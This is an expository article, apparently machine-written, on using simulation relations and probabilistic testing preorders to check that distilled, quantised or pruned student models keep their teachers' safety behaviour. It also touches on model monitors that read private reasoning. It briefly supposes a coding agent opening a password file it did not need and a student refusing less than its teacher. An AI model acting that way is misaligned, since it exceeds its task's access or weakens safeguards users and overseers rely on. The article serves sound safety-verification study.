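# Simulation relations as a check that a distilled or compressed model keeps its teacher's behaviour

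## What does it mean for a student model to keep its teacher's behaviour?

Model compression replaces a large machine-learning model, the teacher, with a smaller one, the student, that does nearly the same job. Developers do this because large models are slow, expensive to run, and too big to fit on a phone or in a car. They usually judge the result by comparing the two models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Computer scientists who study programs and communication protocols have a stricter way to compare two systems, called a simulation relation. It pairs states of one system with states of another so that the second can match any step the first can take, and the resulting states are also paired. If such a relation held between a student and its teacher, some of what testers had established about the teacher's safety would also hold for the student without new tests.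 Whether this can work for learned models depends first on what "the same behaviour" means.

### Making a model smaller

Distillation trains the student on what the teacher produces. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 trained smaller classifiers on synthetic data generated by teachers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its classical form in 2015, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate the difference with a picture of a cat. The training label is just "cat", but the teacher's output might be 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit, which also shows that this cat looks rather like a fox. Training then reduces the sum of the student's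 error on the true label and a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. When the teacher is proprietary, developers may see only its text and train the student on that. Either way, distillation aims to preserve the teacher's outputs on average over the inputs in the training set.

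Quantisation usually keeps the network's layout but stores its numbers with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes a typical reduction from 16 or 32 bits per number to 8, 4 or even 2. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so nearly every weight changes slightly. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) treats the effect as noise, which a trained network can usually tolerate if the number of bits is not too small. The aim is to keep each weight, and so the function that the network computes, close to the original.

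Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Li and colleagues formulate it as finding the pruned network with the highest accuracy on a dataset within a given budget. This objective does not include the original network's outputs, so a pruned network counts as fully successful if it gets as many answers right as the original, even if they are different ones. In practice developers mix the methods. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes a common pipeline that prunes a model and then distils the unpruned original into what is left, so it makes sense to call the smaller model the student whichever method produced it.

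### What an observer can record

When comparing two models, behaviour means whatever an outside observer could record. A classifier takes an input and returns either a label or a list of probabilities over labels, and whether two classifiers behave the same can depend on which of these the observer records. If the teacher is confident that a picture shows a cat, a student that gives 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for fox matches the teacher's label but not its confidence. A system that passes doubtful cases to a human would treat the two models differently.

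For a text generator, the record is a whole text. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fang and colleagues express the probability of a complete output as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens. The model's behaviour is therefore a distribution over texts for each prompt, which is much harder to match than a list of labels. This is partly because token-by-token distillation usually trains the student to continue reference text from the teacher or a dataset, but in use the student continues its own text. If the student departs from the teacher early, it can reach a context where training never compared the two.

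An agent is a model that takes actions such as calling tools, editing files and sending messages. Its behaviour includes every action on the way to the result. Two coding agents can deliver the same working patch even though one of them opened a password file it didn't need to read. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) lists tool-use policy and recovery from failed attempts among the things that a task-success score leaves out, and argues more generally that matching a teacher on one observable does not imply matching it on others. Anyone comparing a student with its teacher therefore has to choose the observable first. For example, a developer's monitoring system may record a model's private reasoning text that customers can't see, so two models can match in everything a customer sees but differ in what the monitoring system records.

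### A chat assistant as a process

Classifiers, text generators and agents can all be described as probabilistic processes. For a bank's chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far. The customer acts by sending a message, the model draws a reply at random from a distribution that depends on the conversation, and the longer conversation becomes the new state. When a customer asks for a password reset, for example, the assistant might ask for proof of identity with probability 0.98 and reset the password at once with probability 0.02. The model sets these probabilities, but the description assigns no probability to the customer asking for a reset or wording the request in a particular way. A choice left open like this is called nondeterministic.

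*Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* (Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues, 2008) gives the general definition of a process, which has a set of states, a set of action labels and a set of transitions. Each transition leads from a state s, under an action a, to a probability distribution Δ over next states. A state may have several transitions with the same label, in which case the description leaves open which distribution applies. For example, if the operator can switch the bank's assistant between a cautious and a talkative setting, the same message leads to one of two distributions. Fixing all the customer's and operator's choices leaves only chance, so the process becomes a Markov chain. Deng and colleagues also distinguish visible actions from internal ones. In a comparison made from the customer's side, the assistant's private reasoning would count as internal.

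An average over how often real customers ask for resets would not support a safety claim, because an attacker does not behave like the average customer. A customer who asks once gets an unchecked reset with probability 0.02, while one who opens ten fresh conversations gets at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. If the description leaves the customer's choices open, a safety claim has to hold for both customers. Deng and colleagues treat open choices similarly. Their test is a process with certain states marked as successes, and it runs alongside the process under examination. The result is a set of success probabilities, because different ways of settling the open choices can give different values.

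### Equal scores, equivalence and inclusion

People who report that a student has kept its teacher's behaviour often mean only that the two have equal average scores. Wang calls the inference from equal scores to equal capabilities the "retention assumption". The inference is not logically valid, because two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may have no errors in common, in which case they disagree on 20 questions. Such differences also occur in practice. Von Rad and colleagues found that retained performance does not indicate preserved safety, and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that the two models' predictive distributions can still differ greatly even when the student performs well.

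A student is equivalent to its teacher if, after any sequence of messages, it gives each reply with the same probability as the teacher. Li and colleagues describe a version for networks with numerical outputs that allows some error. It requires |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in a chosen domain, where f is the original network, f′ the compressed one and ε the permitted error. Equivalence is symmetric, so it rules out improvements as well as defects, and a student that had lost one of its teacher's unwanted behaviours would not be equivalent.

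Inclusion runs in one direction only, requiring that the teacher could have done whatever the student does. This needs some care when replies are random. In an invented example, the teacher responds to one prompt with a correct reply 90% of the time, a wrong but harmless one 9% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time. "No reply" in the table means that the model stops. A polite refusal is text, so it would count as a reply.

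| Model | Correct | Wrong but harmless | Harmful | No reply | Only replies the teacher can give? | Within the teacher once probabilities count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| Student A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0% | yes | yes |
| Student B | 90% | 4% | 0% | 6% | yes | yes |
| Student C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | yes | no |
| Student D | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | yes | no |

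Student C shows that comparing lists of possible replies is not enough, because it gives only replies that the teacher can give, yet its behaviour is disastrous. Inclusion has to count probabilities. No reply may be more likely from the student than from the teacher, though the student may give no reply where the teacher would have given one. Student B passes this test. Student D fails because it gives the correct reply more often than the teacher does, even though most people would prefer it to the teacher. Inclusion is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a student to be as safe as its teacher. Open choices in the teacher's behaviour make the test less strict, because the student only has to match one of the available distributions. If the teacher had a cautious setting that produced student D's percentages, D would pass.

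Distillation does not aim at inclusion. Suppose a student gives 5% of its probability to a reply that the teacher never gives, and keeps the rest in proportion. The divergence D(p‖q) between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q is then −ln 0.95, about 0.05. If the student instead never gives a reply that the teacher gives 5% of the time, the divergence is infinite. The usual loss therefore penalises omissions far more heavily than additions, whereas inclusion rules out additions and allows omissions when silence replaces them. A student that is more predictable than its teacher can also violate inclusion. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that language-model students produced noticeably narrower distributions than their teachers. Unless the student falls silent, the probability taken from rare replies goes to common ones, which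 the student then gives more often than the teacher does.

### Borrowing the teacher's safety tests

Inclusion is nevertheless the natural target when the teacher has already passed safety tests. The tests gave some assurance that the teacher does not do certain bad things, and a student that does only what the teacher does will not do them either. Developers already argue roughly this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro and less capable than it. Pro had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", its thresholds for dangerous abilities, so the company wrote that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

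The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, allows the same argument. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment. To do so, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. Such a model does not need independent external evaluation. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, most of the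 effort goes into Opus.

These are inclusion arguments about capability, and they rest largely on scores. Scores are reasonable evidence on questions such as whether a model could help to build a weapon, where a weaker model is probably less dangerous, but they are a poor guide to how a model behaves. A student can lose some of its teacher's knowledge and some of its teacher's tendency to refuse. It would then score lower on every capability benchmark but answer requests that the teacher would have refused. The code's condition about known differences covers this case only if somebody has checked whether the student refuses less.

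Even a proof of inclusion would give a guarantee only relative to the teacher. If the teacher gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the student may do so too, and it may also share any flaw in the teacher that no tester found. The Commission's chapter allows for this dependence. When a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference for the dependent model or put that model through everything it had skipped.

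### Safety and liveness

It also matters which properties the tests established for the teacher, because some good properties can be lost when behaviour is restricted. Computer scientists divide requirements into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. For example, a bank's assistant must never reset a password before it has checked the customer's identity. If the assistant breaks this rule, it does so at a definite moment, and a finite transcript is enough to prove it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who asks for a balance eventually getting one. No finite transcript can refute this, since the answer might still come.

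The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that never acts satisfies every safety property but does nothing good. Likewise, a student that never replies stays within any teacher's behaviour, so inclusion can protect customers from unchecked resets but cannot guarantee that they are told their balances. For processes with finitely many states, the exact form of inclusion is the simulation preorder, so a computer might be able to verify a claim of inclusion. The remaining questions are whether an efficient algorithm can do the checking and whether its result carries over to learned models, whose states nobody has listed.

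## What is the simulation preorder for finite probabilistic processes?

In 1984 Rocco De Nicola and Matthew Hennessy proposed treating two processes as equivalent unless some test can tell them apart. Wang Yi and Kim Larsen extended the idea in 1992 to processes that combine chance with open choices, but left two problems unsolved. Their comparison covers infinitely many possible tests, so they wanted an equivalent description that does not mention tests. They also wanted a complete set of algebraic laws for the comparison. Deng and colleagues solved both problems for finite processes in 2008. They solved the first with two relations, the simulation preorder and the stricter failure simulation, which also takes account of what a process fails to do.

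### States, choices and silent steps

The notation s –a→ Δ means a transition from state s, under action a, to the distribution Δ. Deng and colleagues write their processes in a small probabilistic version of Tony Hoare's CSP (communicating sequential processes). In this language, 0 is a process that has stopped, and a.P performs the action a and then continues as P. There are three kinds of choice. P ½⊕ Q continues as P or Q with probability ½ each, and other probabilities can replace the ½. P □ Q leaves the choice to whoever is interacting with the process. In P ⊓ Q the choice is internal to the process, and nobody outside can influence it. Two processes can also run in parallel and perform some of their actions jointly.

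The bank's chat assistant needs all three: ⊕ for the model's reply, □ for the customer's message and ⊓ for the operator's cautious or talkative setting.

Internal actions, such as private reasoning, are silent steps and all carry the label τ. An observer can't count silent steps, so the comparison should not depend on their number. Deng and colleagues therefore use weak transitions. Θ =a⇒ Θ′ means that the distribution Θ can reach Θ′ by taking finitely many silent steps (possibly none), then the action a, then possibly more silent steps. During a silent step, part of the probability may move while the rest stays, but for a visible action, every state that has positive probability at that point must be able to perform the action.

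### Matching one distribution with another

Every step ends in a distribution, so matching steps means matching distributions. Suppose a relation R pairs single states of the student with distributions over the teacher's states. Deng and colleagues extend, or "lift", R to pairs of distributions. The lifted relation holds between Δ and Θ if it is possible to write

Δ = Σ pᵢ·sᵢ and Θ = Σ pᵢ·Φᵢ, with sᵢ R Φᵢ for every i.

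We split the student's distribution into pieces that each lie on a single state, and match each piece with a distribution that R pairs with its state. The matched distributions, weighted by the sizes of their pieces, must add up to exactly the teacher's distribution. This matching amounts to a weight function, or coupling.

Student B from the earlier invented example, which stays silent in some cases where the teacher would reply, shows how this works.

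| Piece of student B's probability | Student's state after the prompt | Matched with this much of the teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about to reply correctly | 0.90 of correct |
| 0.04 | about to give a wrong but harmless reply | 0.04 of wrong but harmless |
| 0.05 | stopped | 0.05 of wrong but harmless |
| 0.01 | stopped | 0.01 of harmful |

The probabilities matched to the states in the right-hand column add up exactly to the teacher's distribution. The stopped state appears twice because a state's probability can be split between rows, and it can be paired with any state because it has no further steps to match. No such table exists for student D, which replied correctly 95% of the time. However its 0.95 is split, all of it must be matched to teacher states that can give the correct reply, and those states have a total probability of only 0.90.

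R pairs a state with a distribution rather than with another state because two processes may make the same random choice at different moments. Suppose the teacher chooses between greeting the customer in English and in French, with equal probability, before the conversation opens. The student makes the same choice silently just after the conversation opens. The student's opening state can still lead to either greeting, but each of the teacher's states can lead to only one, so neither matches it alone. The distribution that gives each teacher state probability one half does match it. If R related only single states, this student would fail the check even though no customer could notice the difference.

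### Simulation and failure simulation

R is a simulation if it satisfies the following matching condition:

- If s R Θ and s –a→ Δ, then Θ =a⇒ Θ′ for some Θ′ such that the lifted relation holds between Δ and Θ′.

The condition means that whenever the student can take a step from s, the teacher can take the same step from Θ, with any silent steps it needs, and end in a distribution that matches the student's piece by piece. Each matched pair of pieces is again in R, so the condition also applies to every later step. If the student's step is silent, the teacher may match it with silent steps or stay where it is.

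A failure simulation must also satisfy a refusal condition:

- If s R Θ and s refuses the set of actions X, then Θ can reach, by silent steps alone, some Θ′ that refuses X.

A state refuses a set of actions X if it can perform none of them and has no silent step left to take. A distribution refuses X if all its states do. Whenever the student refuses X, the teacher must be able to reach a point where it refuses X too. A model that is still reasoning privately has not yet refused anything, because it has silent steps left, and politely declining a request is an action rather than a refusal in this sense.

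These conditions concern states. To compare whole processes, Deng and colleagues ask whether the teacher can reach, in zero or more silent steps, a distribution that matches the student's initial distribution under some simulation. If so, the student is below the teacher in the simulation preorder, written student ≾ teacher. The initial silent steps matter if the coin tosses come in the other order. The student's language is then already chosen but the teacher's is not, so the teacher has to toss its coin before the matching can start.

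The failure-simulation preorder runs in the opposite direction to the simulation preorder. If the teacher can match all the student's steps and refusals, then the teacher is below the student. The direction changes because the simulation preorder ranks a process higher when it can do more, while the failure-simulation preorder ranks it higher when it guarantees more. Every failure simulation also satisfies the matching condition for simulation, so a student that passes the stricter failure-simulation comparison also passes the simulation comparison.

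Where the teacher leaves a choice open, both relations let the student settle it, even by chance. Suppose the teacher has two settings, one producing the percentages 90, 9 and 1 and the other 95, 5 and 0. A student that always produces 92.5, 7 and 0.5 matches the teacher, though it matches neither setting alone. The teacher's state can be split in half, with each half following one setting, and the average is exactly the student's distribution.

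### What a test measures

Tests are written in the same language as processes, with an added special action that marks the success states. In *Remarks on Testing Probabilistic Processes*, Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues describe tests as representing the ways users or other processes can interact with a process. A test could represent a customer with a simple request or an attacker with a long script. The test and the process being tested perform every visible action together.

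To find the success probability, one works backwards through the combined process. A success state has the value 1, and a state where the process is stuck has the value 0. For any other state, one picks an available step and averages the values of the states it leads to. Different picks can give different averages, so a test yields a set of outcomes.

There are two natural ways to compare such sets:

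- P is below Q in the may preorder if, for every test, each outcome of P has an outcome of Q that is at least as high.
- P is below Q in the must preorder if, for every test, each outcome of Q has an outcome of P that is at least as low.

Deng and colleagues show that, for finite processes, the may preorder compares only the highest success probabilities and the must preorder only the lowest. They also prove that if P is below Q in the must preorder, then Q is below P in the may preorder.

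The person who writes a test decides what "success" stands for, and it can be something unwelcome. If it stands for a leaked password, the highest probability of success matters, and a student below its teacher in the may preorder is no more likely to leak the password in the worst case. If success stands for a fraud warning, the lowest probability matters, and a student above its teacher in the must preorder is at least as likely to give the warning in the worst case.

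Student B's results differ under the two. A test that sends the prompt and succeeds if the reply is harmful has a 0.01 probability of success with the teacher and 0 with student B. A test that succeeds on any reply has a probability of 1 with the teacher and 0.94 with student B, so the guaranteed chance of success is lower with the student.

### Two processes with the same transcripts

Deng and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two processes, P and Q, that look alike from outside. Their actions are just letters, but we can think of a as opening a conversation, b and c as two questions, and d, e, f and g as four replies. After a, each process is in one of two hidden states with equal probability. A customer can then ask one of the questions.

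| Process | Hidden state 1 (probability ½) | Hidden state 2 (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| P | b gets d, c gets e | b gets f, c gets g |
| Q | b gets d, c gets g | b gets f, c gets e |

With either process, a customer who asks b gets d or f with equal probability, and one who asks c gets e or g with equal probability. The processes differ only in which answers come from the same hidden state, and a customer who can ask just one question never sees two answers from the same state.

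The test T performs a and then has an open choice between two branches, each of which begins with a coin toss. In the left branch, depending on the toss, the test either performs b and succeeds on d, or performs c and succeeds on e. In the right branch, it either performs b and succeeds on f, or performs c and succeeds on g.

Suppose T runs with P. In hidden state 1, the left branch succeeds however the coin lands, and the right branch always fails. In hidden state 2, the reverse is true. The open choice can be settled differently in each hidden state, so the set of outcomes is ½·{0, 1} + ½·{0, 1} = {0, ½, 1}. Now suppose T runs with Q. In hidden state 1, the left branch succeeds if the coin selects b and fails if it selects c, and the right branch does the opposite, so each branch succeeds with probability ½. Hidden state 2 gives the same odds, so every way of settling the choice gives ½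 and the set of outcomes is {½}.

The highest outcome is 1 for P and ½ for Q, so P is not below Q in the may preorder. The lowest outcome is 0 for P and ½ for Q, so Q is not below P in the must preorder. Exchanging e and g in the test reverses the roles of the two processes, so neither simulates the other.

This verdict rests on the strong assumption that whatever settles the open choice in T may depend on the hidden state of P, which no customer can see. Deng and colleagues note that several earlier equivalences, based on traces (sequences of visible actions) and similar records, do not distinguish P from Q. The assumption is cautious, which suits a safety claim, but it means a simulation check could reject a student for a difference that no real user would notice.

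### Why one relation can replace every test

The main theorems are that, for finite processes, the may-testing preorder is the same as the simulation preorder, and the must-testing preorder is the same as the failure-simulation preorder.

By each theorem, if there is a simulation between a student and its teacher, the bound on success probabilities holds for all tests, including attacks that nobody has thought of. If no simulation exists, there is a test on which the student's highest success probability exceeds the teacher's, though that test may be one like T whose choices depend on hidden states.

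To prove that simulation bounds test results, Deng and colleagues first show that the relation still holds when the same test runs alongside both processes. They then work backwards through the steps to show that the simulating process has at least as high a maximum success probability. The proof for failure simulation has the same outline but needs more care, because a silent step can never raise the maximum success probability but can lower the minimum, for instance by leading out of a success state into a dead end. They therefore use a version of the relation that ignores what happens after success.

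The converse is harder, and the proof goes through a logic for describing processes. It has four kinds of formula:

- ⟨a⟩φ holds if the process can perform a and then satisfy φ.
- φ ∧ ψ holds if the process satisfies both φ and ψ.
- p·φ ⊕ (1−p)·ψ holds if, after silent steps, the process can split into a share p that satisfies φ and a remainder that satisfies ψ.
- ref(X) holds if the process can come to rest refusing X. Only the proof about failure simulation needs it.

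Every finite process has a characteristic formula, which describes everything that it can do. For student B this is

⟨prompt⟩(0.90·⟨correct⟩⊤ ⊕ 0.04·⟨wrong⟩⊤ ⊕ 0.06·⊤),

where ⊤ is true of every process. The teacher satisfies this formula, and the way to split its probability is the one in the table for student B. Deng and colleagues prove that any process that satisfies the student's characteristic formula simulates the student. They then translate each formula into a characteristic test with a target value, such that a process satisfies the formula exactly when it can reach the target. Now suppose that the teacher does at least as well as the student on every test. It then reaches the target for the student's own formula, so it satisfies that formula and therefore simulates the student.

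The translation is awkward only for φ ∧ ψ, because a test has to check both φ and ψ but a process runs only once. Deng and colleagues let the test choose at random between a test for φ and a test for ψ, each with its own success action so that the results stay separate. An outcome is then a list of probabilities instead of a single probability. The argument still applies to tests with one success action, because an earlier theorem by some of the same researchers shows that tests with many success actions distinguish no more finite processes than tests with one.

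Roberto Segala introduced lists of success actions. In 1996 he characterised a version of the two testing preorders by the probabilities of traces and failures, and in 2003 Nancy Lynch, Segala and Frits Vaandrager showed that the trace-based preorder coincides with a form of simulation. Considering only processes without silent steps, Bengt Jonsson and Wang Yi described both preorders through chains of traces and failures in 1995, and the may preorder through a simulation in 2002. Their simulation is weaker than the one in the 2008 paper. Tests that take silent steps can distinguish more processes than tests that do not, even when the processes have no silent steps.

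Deng and Tiu (2012), in *Characterisations of Testing Preorders for a Finite Probabilistic π-Calculus*, extend the method to a richer language, in which processes can send one another channel names and so acquire new connections as they run. Several definitions of simulation are plausible there, depending on whether the simulating process can choose its matching step based on which name arrives. Only the most permissive definition, which allows this, coincides with may testing. The others reject some pairs of processes that no test can distinguish.

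### A model inside a larger system

A bank's assistant may sit behind a filter, call a tool that reads account data, and pass difficult cases to another model. Deng and colleagues prove that every operator of their language, including parallel composition, preserves both preorders. So if student ≾ teacher, then the student running with a given filter is below the teacher running with the same filter. This also holds when several parts change at once. If a planning student and a checking student are each simulated by their teachers, the pair of students is simulated by the pair of teachers. Without this property, a developer would have to repeat the comparison for every product that contains the student.

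P and Q show that weaker comparisons can lack the property. When T is the rest of the system, the highest probability of success is 1 with P and one half with Q, even though somebody who compared only the transcripts of individual customers would accept Q as a replacement for P.

The guarantee covers only systems that interact with the model through its visible actions. If the comparison treats the model's private reasoning as silent, the theorem does not apply to a system with a monitor that reads that reasoning.

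The bound can also be uninformative. Suppose the surrounding software waits for a reply but may give up at any moment and hand the customer to an old chatbot with no safeguards. If the software's description gives no probability for giving up, the worst case with the teacher already includes the software giving up at once. A student that rarely replies then counts as no worse than the teacher, even though in service it would send far more customers to the old chatbot.

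### The student that does nothing

The silent student described earlier has no steps to match, so every teacher simulates it. Deng and colleagues include this fact in their complete set of laws for the simulation preorder as the inequality 0 ⊑ P, where ⊑ means "is below".

Another of these laws, a.P □ b.Q = a.P ⊓ b.Q, equates a process that offers its user both a and b with one that silently chooses one of them and offers only that. May testing cannot distinguish the two, because each could do a and each could do b. So a teacher that always lets customers either see their balance or block a stolen card simulates a student that sometimes offers only the balance. The relation rules out actions that the teacher would never take, but it does not guarantee that a customer can block a stolen card when they need to.

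Failure simulation rejects both students. The silent one refuses every action, so the teacher would have to be able to do the same, and it cannot. The other can settle in a state that refuses the action of blocking the card, and the teacher has no such state.

Duties often mix the two kinds of requirement. Suppose a teacher, when asked to pay a new recipient, always gives a fraud warning and then makes the payment. Simulation guarantees that the student never pays before giving the warning, since the teacher could not match that step. But a student that does nothing after the request also passes simulation, and the customer gets neither warning nor payment. Failure simulation rules this student out, because after the request it refuses the warning and the teacher never does. The student's duties are still only as strict as the teacher's. If the teacher has a setting that skips the warning,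 and the teacher's description doesn't fix that setting, the student may skip the warning every time.

The stricter relation leaves the student little freedom where the teacher has no open choices. In the earlier table, the matching condition prevents any reply from being more likely from the student than from the teacher, and the refusal condition does the same for silence. Each model's percentages add up to 100, so the student's must equal the teacher's. Only student A, an exact copy, satisfies the relation. A developer who wants to allow other students, including better ones, would have to describe the permitted alternatives as open choices.

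### What changes when processes have loops

In the title of the 2008 paper, "finite" means loop-free. A process never returns to an earlier state, and every run ends after a bounded number of steps. A conversation limited to fifty messages is finite in this sense if the number of possible messages is also finite. An assistant that continues for as long as the customer keeps writing is not, and several of the proofs do not apply to it directly because they use induction on the number of remaining steps.

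The definition of weak transitions also fails, as Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues explain in *Testing finitary probabilistic processes* (2009). Their example is a process that silently tosses a coin, performs the action *a* if it lands one way, and otherwise starts again. It eventually performs *a* with probability 1, and no test can distinguish it from a process that performs *a* straight away. But after *n* tosses, the process is still in the loop with probability 1/2ⁿ. No finite number of silent steps leads to a distribution in which every state can perform *a*, so the looping process does not simulate the simple one under the 2008 definition.

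Their remedy allows infinitely many silent steps. At each step, some of the probability stops and the rest moves on, and the result is the sum of everything that has stopped, here ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If some probability never stops, the sum is below 1, and the missing part represents divergence, an endless run of silent steps. With this change, both characterisations hold again for all processes with finitely many states and finitely many transitions from each state, including those with loops.

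These results do not hold in general for processes with infinitely many states. Deng and colleagues list counterexamples to several steps of the theory, including the claim that failure simulation implies the must preorder. Even the result of a test becomes ambiguous. In one example, a process moves silently along an endless chain of states b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. At state bₖ it may leave the chain, in which case it offers *a* with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ and otherwise stops. The later it leaves, the closer its chance of performing *a* comes to 1, but no way of settling the choices makes it exactly 1. One standard method of computing outcomes takes the limit, so it treats the process as no worse than one that certainly performs *a*. Another considers each way of settling the choices separately, so it ranks the process as worse. The two methods agree when there are finitely many states.

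Divergence also weakens must testing. A process that may loop silently from the start fails every test that requires it to do anything, so must testing cannot tell such processes apart. *Real-Reward Testing for Probabilistic Processes* (Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues, 2011) compares two processes that both have a silent loop in their first state and that ordinary may and must tests cannot separate. It assigns a reward of −1 to an action *a* and a reward of 2 to a later action *b*. The total for one process is never negative, but the other can end with a loss. If *a* stands for debiting an account and *b* for delivering what the customer paid for, the second process can debit the account without delivering. When endless silent runs are impossible and the number of states is finite, must testing with negative rewards gives the same preorder as ordinary must testing, and hence as failure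 simulation.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Approach to Probabilistic Testing Equivalences*, use fair testing rather than must testing for this reason. Without probabilities, a process passes a fair test if success remains possible from every state that the process and test can reach together. A process that may go round a silent loop, but can always leave it to perform a, is then equivalent to one that performs a directly, while a process that can enter a loop with no exit is not. They extend fair and may testing to probabilistic processes with recursion, and prove that parallel composition preserves the resulting equivalences. A hard limit on the length of a language model's private reasoning would rule out endless silent runs, so the choice between must and fair testing would matter much less.

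## Which safety guarantees pass from teacher to student?

Developers usually write safety requirements as sentences, such as "the assistant leaks a password in at most 1% of conversations", rather than as tests. To know which requirements carry over from teacher to student, we need a precise language for stating them and a proof that simulation preserves them. Both exist for Markov chains. But if the teacher and student always reply, the teacher simulates the student only when they behave identically, so a student safer than its teacher fails the check. Several changes to the definition of simulation let safer students pass, and each one affects which guarantees carry over.

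### A language for statements about probability

PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, is a common language for statements about Markov chains. Its formulas use state labels instead of actions. In the bank's assistant, a state might be labelled *leak* if the latest reply contains a password. Katoen, Song and Zhang also use labelled states in *Probably Safe or Live* (2014), and note that their results carry over to labelled actions.

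Some formulas describe a single run of the process:

- XΦ means that Φ is true in the next state.
- Φ U Ψ ("until") means that Ψ becomes true at some point and Φ is true at every step before that.
- Φ W Ψ ("weak until") means the same, except that Ψ may never become true if Φ stays true for ever.
- ◇Φ means that Φ becomes true at some point, and □Φ means that Φ is always true.

Square brackets with a subscript bound the probability of such runs. For example, [◇leak]≤0.01 is true in a state if the probability of ever reaching a leak from that state is at most 0.01. One formula can contain another, so [□[X leak]≤0.1]≥0.99 means that, with probability at least 0.99, the conversation never reaches a point where the next reply leaks a password with probability above 0.1.

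| Formula | Meaning | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| [◇leak]≤0.01 | the probability of a leak is at most 1% | safety |
| [◇leak]<0.01 | the probability of a leak is below 1% | neither |
| [¬pay W warn]≥0.95 | with probability at least 95%, no payment comes before a fraud warning | safety |
| [◇warn]≥0.95 | with probability at least 95%, a fraud warning eventually comes | liveness |
| [¬pay U warn]≥0.95 | with probability at least 95%, a warning comes and no payment comes before it | neither |

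The last column follows the definitions of Katoen and colleagues, who represent all the runs of a process as a tree with a probability on each branch. A property is a safety property if every tree that violates it has some finite top part that makes the violation certain, however the tree continues. It is a liveness property if every finite top part can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. Many properties are neither, but each is equivalent to a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". The safety part of the last row is the formula in the third row.

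### Why "at most 0.5" is a safety property and "below 0.5" is not

To show why the second row differs from the first, Katoen and colleagues use a chain that moves from its start state to a state b with probability 0.4 or a state c with probability 0.4, and stays where it is with probability 0.2. The probability of reaching b is 0.4 within one step, 0.48 within two and 0.496 within three. It approaches 0.5 but stays below it for any finite number of steps. The probability of eventually reaching b is exactly 0.5, so the chain violates "below 0.5", but no finite part of the tree is enough to prove this.

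Suppose a chain violates "at most 0.5" because it eventually reaches b with probability 0.51. The probability of reaching b within n steps rises towards 0.51 as n grows, so it exceeds 0.5 after some finite number of steps. The tree up to that depth proves the violation. For an assistant with a fixed limit on the number of messages, the distinction disappears, because the probability has reached its final value by the last message.

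### Simulation and the safe formulas

Katoen and colleagues then define a safe fragment of PCTL. It contains labels and their negations, combinations of safe formulas with "and" or "or", lower bounds on X and W, and upper bounds on U. The operands of an upper-bounded U must be formulas whose negations are safe. Every formula in the fragment expresses a safety property, and the fragment can express every safety property that PCTL can express without strict bounds such as "below 0.5".

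Their main theorem about simulation states that, for Markov chains, student ≾ teacher (the teacher simulates the student) holds exactly when every safe formula that is true of the teacher is also true of the student. This includes formulas that nobody has thought to write down. If the teacher does not simulate the student, at least one safe formula is true of the teacher but false of the student. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) had proved a similar result for a smaller fragment without the upper bounds on U. Liveness formulas pass from student to teacher, which doesn't help a developer who has tested only the teacher.

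Strict bounds do not prevent a student from inheriting a guarantee. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) include both "below" and "at most" in their own safe fragment. They prove that if one process simulates another, any formula in the fragment that holds for the first also holds for the second. A student simulated by its teacher would therefore inherit "the probability of a leak is below 1%", even though a violation of that guarantee may have no finite proof.

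### Open choices make simulation stricter than the logic

Chadha and Viswanathan's proof also covers processes with open choices, where a formula counts as true only if it holds however those choices are settled. Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues also report in *Flow Faster* (2008) that simulation preserves safe formulas for these processes. The converse fails for them, so a student may satisfy all of the teacher's safe formulas even though the teacher does not simulate the student.

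*Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three possible outcomes. Applied to models, the teacher has two settings, and the student has those two plus a third.

| Setting | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, first setting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both models, second setting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
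| Student only, third setting | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

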